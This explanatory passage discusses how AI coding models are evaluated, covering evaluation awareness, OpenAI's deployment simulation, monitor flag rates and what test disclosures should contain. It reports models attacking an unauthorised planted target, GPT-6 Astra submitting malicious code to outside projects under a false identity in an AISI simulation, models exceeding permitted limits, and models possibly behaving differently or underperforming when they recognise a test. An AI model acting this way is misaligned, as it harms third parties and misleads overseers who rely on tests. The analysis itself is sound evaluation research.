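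The trend continued in November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models had similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and argues that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right, because they are consistent both with unchanged behavior and with worse behavior that appears only outside tests.

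These rates measure only what models write. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in the chain of thought. A model that does mention a grader may still behave as it would have anyway.

OpenAI gave models difficult hacking exercises and planted a second, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted target, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and easy to recognise, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

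That is a good reason to give the result less weight, but it does not show that Astra had spotted the trap. According to OpenAI, Astra mostly reasoned about whether the exercise was intentionally impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built but still attacked the planted target in most runs, so awareness does not reliably lead to good behavior.

Recognising a test could even make a model behave worse, because it may take risks that it believes are harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this kind of risk in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models simulated an entire cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for instance by submitting malicious code under a false identity, and did so more often than GPT-5.6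 Sol or GPT-5.5.

Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence about real projects. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. AISI had not yet determined how much believing the environment was simulated affected Astra's actions. Explicitly prohibiting internet access in the rules reduced the number of runs with this behavior from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500.

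When a code model recognises that it is being tested, this probably affects its correctness scores less than its scores for security and rule-following. Recognising a sorting problem as a test does not make a model able to solve it, although the model could deliberately do badly. Some models can write safer code than they usually do, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when one added sentence asked for it. Recognising a security test could have a similar effect, and the score would then overstate how safe the model's code is for ordinary requests.

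### Making tests more lifelike

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to start from real work. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with a method it calls deployment simulation, using 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to the Codex agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, then had the new model produce that turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace to make them accurate.

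OpenAI tested how realistic the simulated records were by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation it could only guess and would do so 50% of the time, so Sol did only slightly better than chance.

A model inside a simulation may notice clues that an outside judge misses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records. Several models produced the original records, so the increase may partly reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. For this reason, OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by comparing Astra's awareness in the simulation with its awareness in later real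 work.

A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, the drop was about 57%. Stated awareness of being evaluated therefore does not seem to explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

Reviewing all 34 flagged tasks would reveal the false alarms, but finding missed cases among the other 54,184 is much harder. If reviewers checked 300 unflagged tasks at random and found no missed cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. That would be about 540 missed cases, 16 times the number flagged.

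Deployment simulation also requires records of real work, which most outside evaluators do not have and which may contain private code. OpenAI's staff use Codex differently from its customers, so the company treats the results as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for the public.

Evaluators without such records can still mix generated tasks with a few real requests and ask programmers to pick out the real ones. If the programmers do this easily, their reasons will often suggest what to change, such as descriptions that are unusually complete or projects with no unrelated files. A high success rate would be a warning that a model may also recognise the generated tasks, though it would not prove that it does.

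### What to disclose

Readers can judge a generated score only if they know how the test was made and checked, and developers often leave this out. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the GPT-6 Astra system card for giving almost no details of an internal test for false statements, not even the number of test items. That number matters because a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 50 items but less than 1 point with 5,000.

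For the test of 1,000 tasks in the audit example, a useful disclosure might contain the following:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Generators | The names and versions of the models that wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, and whether any of them also took the test |
| Filters | 2,600 tasks generated, 900 removed as too easy and 700 as faulty, with counts for each category before and after |
| Audit sample | 100 programs chosen at random, each judged by two programmers who had not seen the automatic verdict |
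| Error rates | 9 of 42 automatic passes wrong (21%), 2 of 58 automatic failures wrong (3%), corrected score 33% with a 95% interval of 26% to 40% |
| Date | Tasks generated in October 2026, models tested in November, with the versions of all libraries |

Evaluators need to report the two error rates separately because the 89% agreement figure alone would hide that most of the errors raised the score. An evaluator who compares several models should report both rates for each model.

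The date should also cover later corrections. According to the public change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the results on HealthBench, a medical test, on 22 September 2026 because of a configuration error. Without such a log, a reader who found two different scores could not tell whether the model or the test had changed.

A disclosure should also state which properties the test did not measure. In their review of methods for generating data, Zhang and colleagues record whether each study measures a property explicitly, covers it only partly or indirectly, or leaves it out. On that scale, a security score from a static analyser would count as indirect, while one from working exploits would count as explicit.

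Publishing every task would allow the most thorough outside checks, but it would also let the tasks enter future training data. A developer can keep most of the tasks private and still release the audit counts, the generation prompts and a random sample of tasks that it will no longer use for scoring.
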